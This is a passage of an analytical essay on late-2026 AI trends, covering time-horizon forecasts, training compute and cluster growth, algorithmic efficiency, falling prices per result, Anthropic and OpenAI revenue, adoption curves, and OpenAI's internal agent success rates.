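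That curve implies a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, here June 2025, when the curve must have been below the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the sample and scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.6 later scored about 12 hours. Even allowing for the longer horizons that METR's enlarged suite tends to give, the simple S-curve had failed by February.

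Ge and colleagues' curve had nevertheless fitted the old data well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Much of that advantage comes from measuring errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm. Predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while an error of only 5 per cent on a 160-minute horizon adds 64. The curve can therefore bend to fit the last few models and add little to the total error, even if it fits the earlier ones badly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that they checked their curve only against the data used to fit it.

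Their main proposal is a product of two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R).

B is the base model's ability and R is the contribution of reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Each follows its own S-curve over release dates, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. In this account, base models improved exponentially while developers added data and size, then levelled off as that became too expensive. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Replacing the two S-curves with exponentials raises the mean squared error from 204 to 2,875.

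Ge and colleagues also prove, in a simplified case, that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate, and levels off after the last inflection point. A smooth exponential trend could therefore result from a series of separate inventions, and it would end when the inventions stopped.

Under the formula, both S-curves pass their halfway points by June 2026, so each factor can then at most double and the horizon can grow at most fourfold. At the pace in METR's November update, fourfold growth takes a little over seven months, so the horizon would reach this limit around January 2027. The formula also implies that doublings were already slowing by mid-2026. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the two figures come from different tasks. As of November, the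 horizon data alone had not ruled out a product of S-curves.

The perplexity figures are harder to reconcile with an S-curve in which base models passed their inflection point in 2024. Base models should then have been levelling off in 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply that year after years of little change. An S-curve cannot flatten and then steepen again. Anthropic's progress did not slow either. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that it had run 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

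A proponent of the theory could treat the new pretraining methods as a third S-curve. That may well be a fair description of what happened, but the theory could then no longer forecast growth, because nobody knows when a fourth curve will start. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

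A forecast recorded in advance is a fairer test than a curve fitted afterwards. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year, but she withdrew the prediction seven weeks later.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how Cotra had forecast the time horizon AI would reach by December. Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

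METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, half of Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours. The horizon needed to double only once in the remaining ten months to reach her forecast. That pace would have been slower than even the long-run trend, and Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate was too uncertain to support that conclusion by itself. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, it would have had to double roughly every five months to reach 24 hours by December, and Cotra's original median would have looked reasonable. Cotra knew this and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest software tasks in the suite at least once. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks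 or months.

Her January median was based on exponential growth, as were the much higher forecasts that shorter doubling times would have given. The 131-day doubling time gives 42 hours, close to the top of her range, and the 89-day doubling time gives 114 hours, close to her revised guess. If she erred, it was by giving too much weight to the years before 2024. For a forecast one year ahead, the choice of which years to use in estimating the trend mattered more than the choice between an exponential and a gentle S-curve.

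A horizon above 100 hours may also mean something different from a horizon of five hours. One person usually has to do the whole of a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project. Cotra compares long projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred half-minute tasks. If most long software projects can be divided like this, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching jump in ability.

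She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder merely because it has more pieces. Naam has a different objection to such extrapolations, arguing that they greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

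## Trends in compute, efficiency and price

Developers have achieved much of AI's progress by using ever larger amounts of computation. They have also found ways to get the same result with less computation, which is one reason prices have fallen.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has grown much faster since about 2010 than before. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

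When developers don't publish a model's training compute, analysts can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice. For example, an NVIDIA H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

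Outsiders usually don't know how many chips developers used to train the leading closed models of 2026, or for how long. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of November 2026 are more than eight times as big, but outsiders can't check this.

Compute equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar, so these trends are not independent. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. Rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale.

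Frontier training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

### Clusters, chips and capital spending

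The largest runs need clusters, also called AI supercomputers, in which many thousands of linked chips work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives these growth rates for the leading ones:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |

The most powerful cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. If that power demand doubled every year, it would reach about 930 megawatts by November 2026, when Epoch AI described the largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. The power trend has therefore held since it was published, although the same company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), built both Colossus and the current record holder, Colossus 2.

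The computing capacity of the largest AI cluster may grow more slowly from here. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger cluster appears first, the largest cluster's capacity will have grown about 2.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that, if past trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so companies may have to spread training runs over several locations.

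Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year if the clusters used for training grow 2.5-fold a year. Longer training runs explain part of the gap, bringing growth in compute to 3.5-fold a year. The rest of the gap presumably came from developers using a larger share of the biggest clusters or getting more out of each chip, and neither can continue indefinitely.

Chip supply also limits growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a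 year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These figures include the cost of running models, so they are only a rough guide to spending on training. Epoch AI points out that once these companies use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as total production.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally made after their first-quarter results. If each dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power than a year earlier, the 2026 spending would buy about 2.6 times as much as the 2025 spending did, close to the growth in chip sales. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep increasing spending at that pace, the companies would have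 to borrow, draw on reserves or raise money from new investors.

Running AI agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so a count of arithmetic operations doesn't fully measure the capacity to run them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same result. If they can match last year's model with a fifth of the compute, efficiency has risen fivefold. Better network designs, data and training methods all contribute.

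Researchers usually can't observe these improvements directly, so they estimate them from what compute leaves unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't account for. The usual model is

C = A × T,

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is efficiency. Anyone with figures for C and T can calculate A.

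The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit equations relating performance to compute, model size and date.

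Tracking the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score gives a much higher figure. Among models released from 2023 to 2025 and rated on an index of ten benchmarks, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and almost 60-fold a year in a weighted average over levels. The rates for individual levels vary from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, partly because some of the series cover only weeks or months.

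The higher figure measures how fast developers match an ability that someone has already reached. Latecomers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation). Their models also benefit from reasoning training, which moves some of the compute from training to use, and sometimes from training on the benchmarks themselves. The 2.8-fold estimate covers only pretraining and excludes distillation, so it is probably too low for catching up. But the catch-up rate does not show how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed amount of compute, because developers at the frontier have no better model to copy.

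Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. In the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

capability = k × log F + b.

Better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale if they raise b, but if they raise the slope k, the proportion saved grows with the size of the run, and developers with more compute benefit more. Suppose old methods add 1 unit of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, new methods add 1.25 units, and the two perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^22 FLOP with the new methods then matches an old run 3.2 times as large, while a new run of 10^26 FLOP matches an old run 32 times as large.

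*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two major algorithmic improvements saved far more compute at large scales than at small ones. These were the move from LSTM networks, an older design, to the transformers behind today's language models, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Algorithmic progress has raised efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the compute frontier, while smaller developers have gained little more from it than from better hardware. An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated scale and baseline.

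A limit on compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not use the largest algorithmic improvements and would have difficulty discovering them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this argument to the automation of AI research. In the extreme case it considers, even a large improvement in algorithms brings only limited gains in capability until developers have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

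### Price per token and price per result

AI companies usually charge by the token and quote prices per million tokens. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each of several well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less confident that they would last.

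In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend line, which also uses the prices in between, gives 40-fold.

The cost of a result also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied prices by token counts to find what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They then fitted the equation

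log(cost of benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t,

where s is the score, t is time and β₂ is the rate of change in cost at a given score. Between April 2024 and November 2025 the cost fell five- to tenfold a year for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Including all the other models nearly halved the rate. Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap from Epoch AI's estimate by rising token use, a period that leaves out the first years of price cuts, and a much larger number of models per benchmark.

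Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so sellers of such models can't charge much more than the cost of computation. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a fall in price of about threefold a year to better algorithms. This is similar to the figure for pretraining, but it concerns the computation needed to run a model, not to train it.

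A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts tokens. It finds that the cost of a fixed result on five benchmarks has fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The cost falls by an average of 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the cost 75-fold and just under fivefold, so estimates can differ widely because some follow newer abilities. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until rivals catch up, but they did not test this, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

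Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores improve about half as fast when the cost of running the test is held constant.

All of these trends can hold at once, as a made-up example shows:

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
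| Best model in year 0 | 50% | $10.00 | 1 million | $10.00 |
| Cheap model in year 1 | 50% | $0.20 | 7 million | $1.40 |
| Best model in year 1 | 80% | $10.00 | 5 million | $50.00 |

The price per token of a model that scores 50 per cent falls 50-fold, but the cost of getting that score falls only about sevenfold because the cheaper model uses more reasoning tokens. Running the best available model costs five times as much as a year earlier, although the price per token at the top hasn't changed.

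Token use doesn't always rise. Epoch AI gives the example of a FrontierMath score that took 43 million output tokens to reach in April 2025. In December, the same score took 5 million tokens and cost about a third as much, so the cost per token must have nearly tripled.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise in cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown as the horizon has lengthened.

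### Prices across the whole market

Most of these estimates assume a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated how list prices changed across the market between January 2025 and July 2026. The method resembles the one statisticians use for computers, whose quality also keeps improving:

log price = α + β × capability + δ_t.

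Capability is measured on a scale built from benchmark scores, β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the monthly changes in δ_t are the price changes at constant capability. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. The models on sale also became more capable, and given β, that improvement alone would have raised the average log price by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, a price decline of about 40 per cent. An index that followed each model's own price would have shown a fall of only 7 per cent, because sellers seldom change the price of an existing model and most of the improvement arrives with new ones.

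A fall of 40 per cent a year is far smaller than a 50-fold fall. Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap, because Zhu also found that prices per token for the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability fell by just 37 and 57 per cent a year. The studies cover different periods and capability levels, but nobody has fully reconciled them.

Zhu's result also depends on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the distances between models, which the price index uses. In one version of the calculation, this reduced the annual fall in the logarithm of the index from 0.89 to 0.38.

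The fall was also uneven. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting one month later reduces the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

In August 2026 Zhu also published a result on the price per completed task, but withdrew it in a November revision because the data did not support it. The revised estimates even differ in sign:

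| Method | Period | Annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Thirteen-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A longer window takes more months to fill, so its series starts later and covers a different period. The larger problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

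### Which trends are stylised facts

The falling cost of achieving a given benchmark score is the strongest candidate for a stylised fact. The decline appears in knowledge, mathematics, programming and game benchmarks, across many sellers, and in data gathered after the first estimates. Its rate is much less certain, and Zhu's index was flat in early 2026, which is a reason to keep checking whether costs are still falling.

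Growth in clusters and chip supply also counts as a stylised fact. New data show that cluster power has continued to double every year, but growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, so a single rate fits only part of the record. Fivefold annual growth in training compute is well supported from 2020 until about 2025, but it is a projection for the closed models of 2026.

Algorithmic efficiency has clearly improved, but the figure of "threefold a year" depends on the measure used, because the rate differs between small and large runs and between leaders and followers. The evidence that the newest models are becoming more expensive to run comes from three benchmarks and less than two years of data, which is too little to call the trend a stylised fact yet. It is not known whether the market-wide price of a completed task is rising or falling.

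## Trends in users, revenue and adoption

As models have improved and the cost of a given result has fallen, people and firms have spent far more on AI. The main evidence of this growth is AI companies' revenue, their number of users, and surveys of how many firms use AI.

### Revenue and run rates

Until late 2026, outsiders knew the revenue of the leading developers mostly from run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Companies choose how to calculate these figures and when to release them, and nobody has to audit them. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its investors a figure of about $50 billion the same month.

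Better figures now exist for Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, because such a filing must contain audited annual accounts. The sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The annual figures below come from *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (Financial Express, 2026), and the unaudited quarterly figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

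| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | 11.9-fold |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1,382 million | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | 12.3-fold |

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company booked about $35 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September, half the run rate at the end of that month. Both figures can be right, because most of that revenue arrived in the last two quarters.

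Growth also varied widely from quarter to quarter. The published totals imply that revenue grew by 48 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third. A rate of 47 per cent a quarter compounds to 4.6-fold a year, compared with the 12.3-fold growth over the four quarters.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor briefings. Its revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*,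 2026). Growth then seems to have paused. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Each company's growth rate is a safer guide than its revenue level, provided it doesn't change its accounting.

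Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, so some of Anthropic's growth may have come from business that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue grew 4.3-fold in 2025 and about 5.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. These rates describe the market's growth better than Anthropic's twelvefold growth does, though they exclude Google and other companies.

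Some of the revenue doesn't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

### Users and firms

OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The number of users roughly tripled each year until late 2025, then grew by about half over the following year.

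The longest regular series on firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that had recently used AI in producing goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025, or about 1.65-fold a year. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share under the new wording rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is a rate of 1.35-fold a year. Joining the two series would show 2.3-fold growth in about a year, most of it due to the new question.

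The Census figure counts each firm once, so small businesses dominate it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports separately on firms with more than $1 billion in revenue. It found that 40 per cent of them were extending their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

| Series | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 12.3-fold |
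| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | about $3.4 billion | $10 billion | almost 3-fold |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 800 million | 1.2 billion | 1.5-fold |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% | 40% | 1.5-fold |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% | 1.35-fold |

The table suggests that revenue and spending per user grow much faster than the number of users, which in turn grows faster than the share of firms using AI. The part about revenue is well supported. OpenAI's revenue per weekly ChatGPT user roughly doubled in a year, from a little over $4 a quarter to about $8.50. This doesn't mean each user pays twice as much, because most of the company's revenue now comes from business customers, according to its president, Greg Brockman, and ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026.

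Anthropic's filing gives more direct evidence about spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, so customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If that figure holds for all its customers, Anthropic now earns about $9 from those customers and $3.30 from new ones for each dollar of revenue it earned a year ago.

Customers spending at least $100,000 a year increased from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so their number grew as fast as revenue. This is still compatible with most revenue growth coming from existing customers, because a firm joins the group when its spending passes $100,000. An existing customer that goes from $20,000 to $180,000 a year adds to the count.

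The claim that the number of users grows faster than the share of firms using AI is weaker. It clearly held until 2025, with the number of users tripling each year while the Census share grew 1.65-fold. But in the latest year, the number of users grew about as fast as the share of large firms scaling agents, and only slightly faster than the Census share.

### Diffusion curves

These growth factors can mislead when the quantity is a share, because a share has a ceiling. The standard model of how a technology spreads, or diffuses, is the same kind of S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons:

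dF/dt = k × F × (1 − F/K).

F is the share of firms or people who have adopted the technology, K is the share that will eventually adopt it, and k sets the speed of adoption. The proportional growth rate of F starts close to k and has halved by the time F reaches half of K.

One explanation for the S-shape of adoption curves is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, and slows again at the end because few people are left to persuade. Another explanation is that firms differ in how much they would gain. As the technology gets better and cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for a few firms, then for the large group in the middle, and finally for the rest. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. He found that states differed in when adoption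 began, how fast it went and where it levelled off, and that differences in how profitable the new seed was explained much of the variation in speed and final level.

On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the log-odds of the share rise by the same amount, k, every year, so comparing k is fairer when series are at different stages. The log-odds rose by 0.59 in a year for large firms scaling agents, by about 0.43 for ChatGPT's weekly users as a share of the world's population, and at a rate of 0.38 a year for the Census share. On this measure, the share of large firms scaling agents grew faster than the share of people using ChatGPT, which is another reason to doubt the second half of the pattern.

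Early data say little about the ceiling. The Census Bureau's rise from 18 to 22 per cent fits each of these assumptions exactly:

| Assumption | Latest share | Two years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth factor | 22% | 40% | 99% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 22% | 37% | 65% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | 22% | 32% | 38% |

If adoption levels off at 40 per cent, it passed its halfway point during those eight months. Telling the curves apart would take several more years of answers to the same question.

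Revenue has no such fixed ceiling, but it cannot outgrow the economy that pays for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $68 billion a year. If it kept growing 12.3-fold a year, the annual pace would be:

- $0.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2027
- $10 trillion in the third quarter of 2028
- $125 trillion in the third quarter of 2029

World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure that Mint cites. Allowing for growth in world output would delay the date when Anthropic's revenue overtakes it by only a few weeks. Even at the slower 4.6-fold rate, Anthropic's revenue would overtake the 2025 figure by the middle of 2031. Its revenue growth must therefore slow sharply within a few years, but we can't tell from this calculation when the slowdown will start.

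Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue differ widely even one year ahead. In the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) measured eight growth rates from the filing, all of which implied revenue of $193 billion or more for the next year. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave only $82 billion. The run rate had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, so the low forecast requires growth to nearly stop.

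Sources disagree about whether that slowdown marks a bend in the S-curve. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. More than half of the Fortune 500 already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so the number of Fortune 500 companies spending that much can't double again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) instead attributes the slowdown to a few months when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover.

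The October figure favours Mowshowitz's view. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, which suggests that growth had nearly stalled by late summer. The run rate then rose by 14 per cent in October. Such a rise would be unlikely in a market close to saturation, although one month is little evidence. OpenAI's run rate was flat that autumn, so customers may simply have switched from OpenAI.

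### Whether organisations limit the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it to electricity and the internet, which also changed a great deal but did so gradually. Their case that organisational change limits the speed of deployment has four main premises:

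1. Better models have economic effects only after someone builds them into useful products and people change how they work in order to use them. Each of these steps takes time.
2. Where mistakes are costly, organisations adopt new methods slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 systems that make predictions about individuals, for example in courts and hospitals, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old.
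3. The largest gains require organisations to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They benefited once they had redesigned the factory around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took nearly 40 years from the first power stations.
4. AI has not clearly escaped this pattern. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

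AI revenue has grown much faster than revenue from earlier technologies. Google's annual revenue grew from about $0.4 billion in 2002 to $22 billion in 2008. Anthropic's revenue was $0.4 billion in 2024 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its customers pay according to how much they use its models, so unused subscriptions can't explain this growth. Existing customers also increased their spending ninefold, which weakens the fourth premise, since that premise rests on evidence from 2024 that people used AI only lightly.

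But revenue can grow rapidly while most organisations change slowly, because a few early adopters can multiply their spending many times. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and much of the demand comes from programmers, who can use a coding agent without their firm having to reorganise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is also still small. At the third-quarter rate, it comes to $108 billion a year, or about 0.09 per cent of world output.

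The adoption surveys test the argument more directly and support a milder version of it. The economic historian Paul David estimated that electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of American factory power around 1900 and about half around 1920. On an S-curve, growth at that pace takes about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. The share of American firms using AI would take about 12 years to make the same rise at the latest Census rate, and the share of large firms scaling agents would take about seven and a half, if both eventually reach 100 per cent.

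This comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electricity, because the Census survey counts a firm as a user if it uses AI at all, whereas David's figures measure how much of the work electricity did. A firm may also extend its use of agents without reorganising much, and McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right that organisations change more slowly than AI spending grows, but their expectation that the process will take several decades seems less certain.

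## The gap between test results and real work

Organisations may have changed slowly because AI systems do less in ordinary work than their test scores suggest. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people, that it can be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A model could therefore do badly in an office despite doing well on a soundly scored benchmark.

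Detailed evidence from real work has existed only since September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

A November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
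| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely between kinds of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
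| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

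OpenAI did not time people on these tasks, whereas METR does for its benchmark. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably inflates the agents' success rates, since vague tasks are likely to be both harder to do and harder to judge. The November figures come from an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so they don't simply continue the September series.

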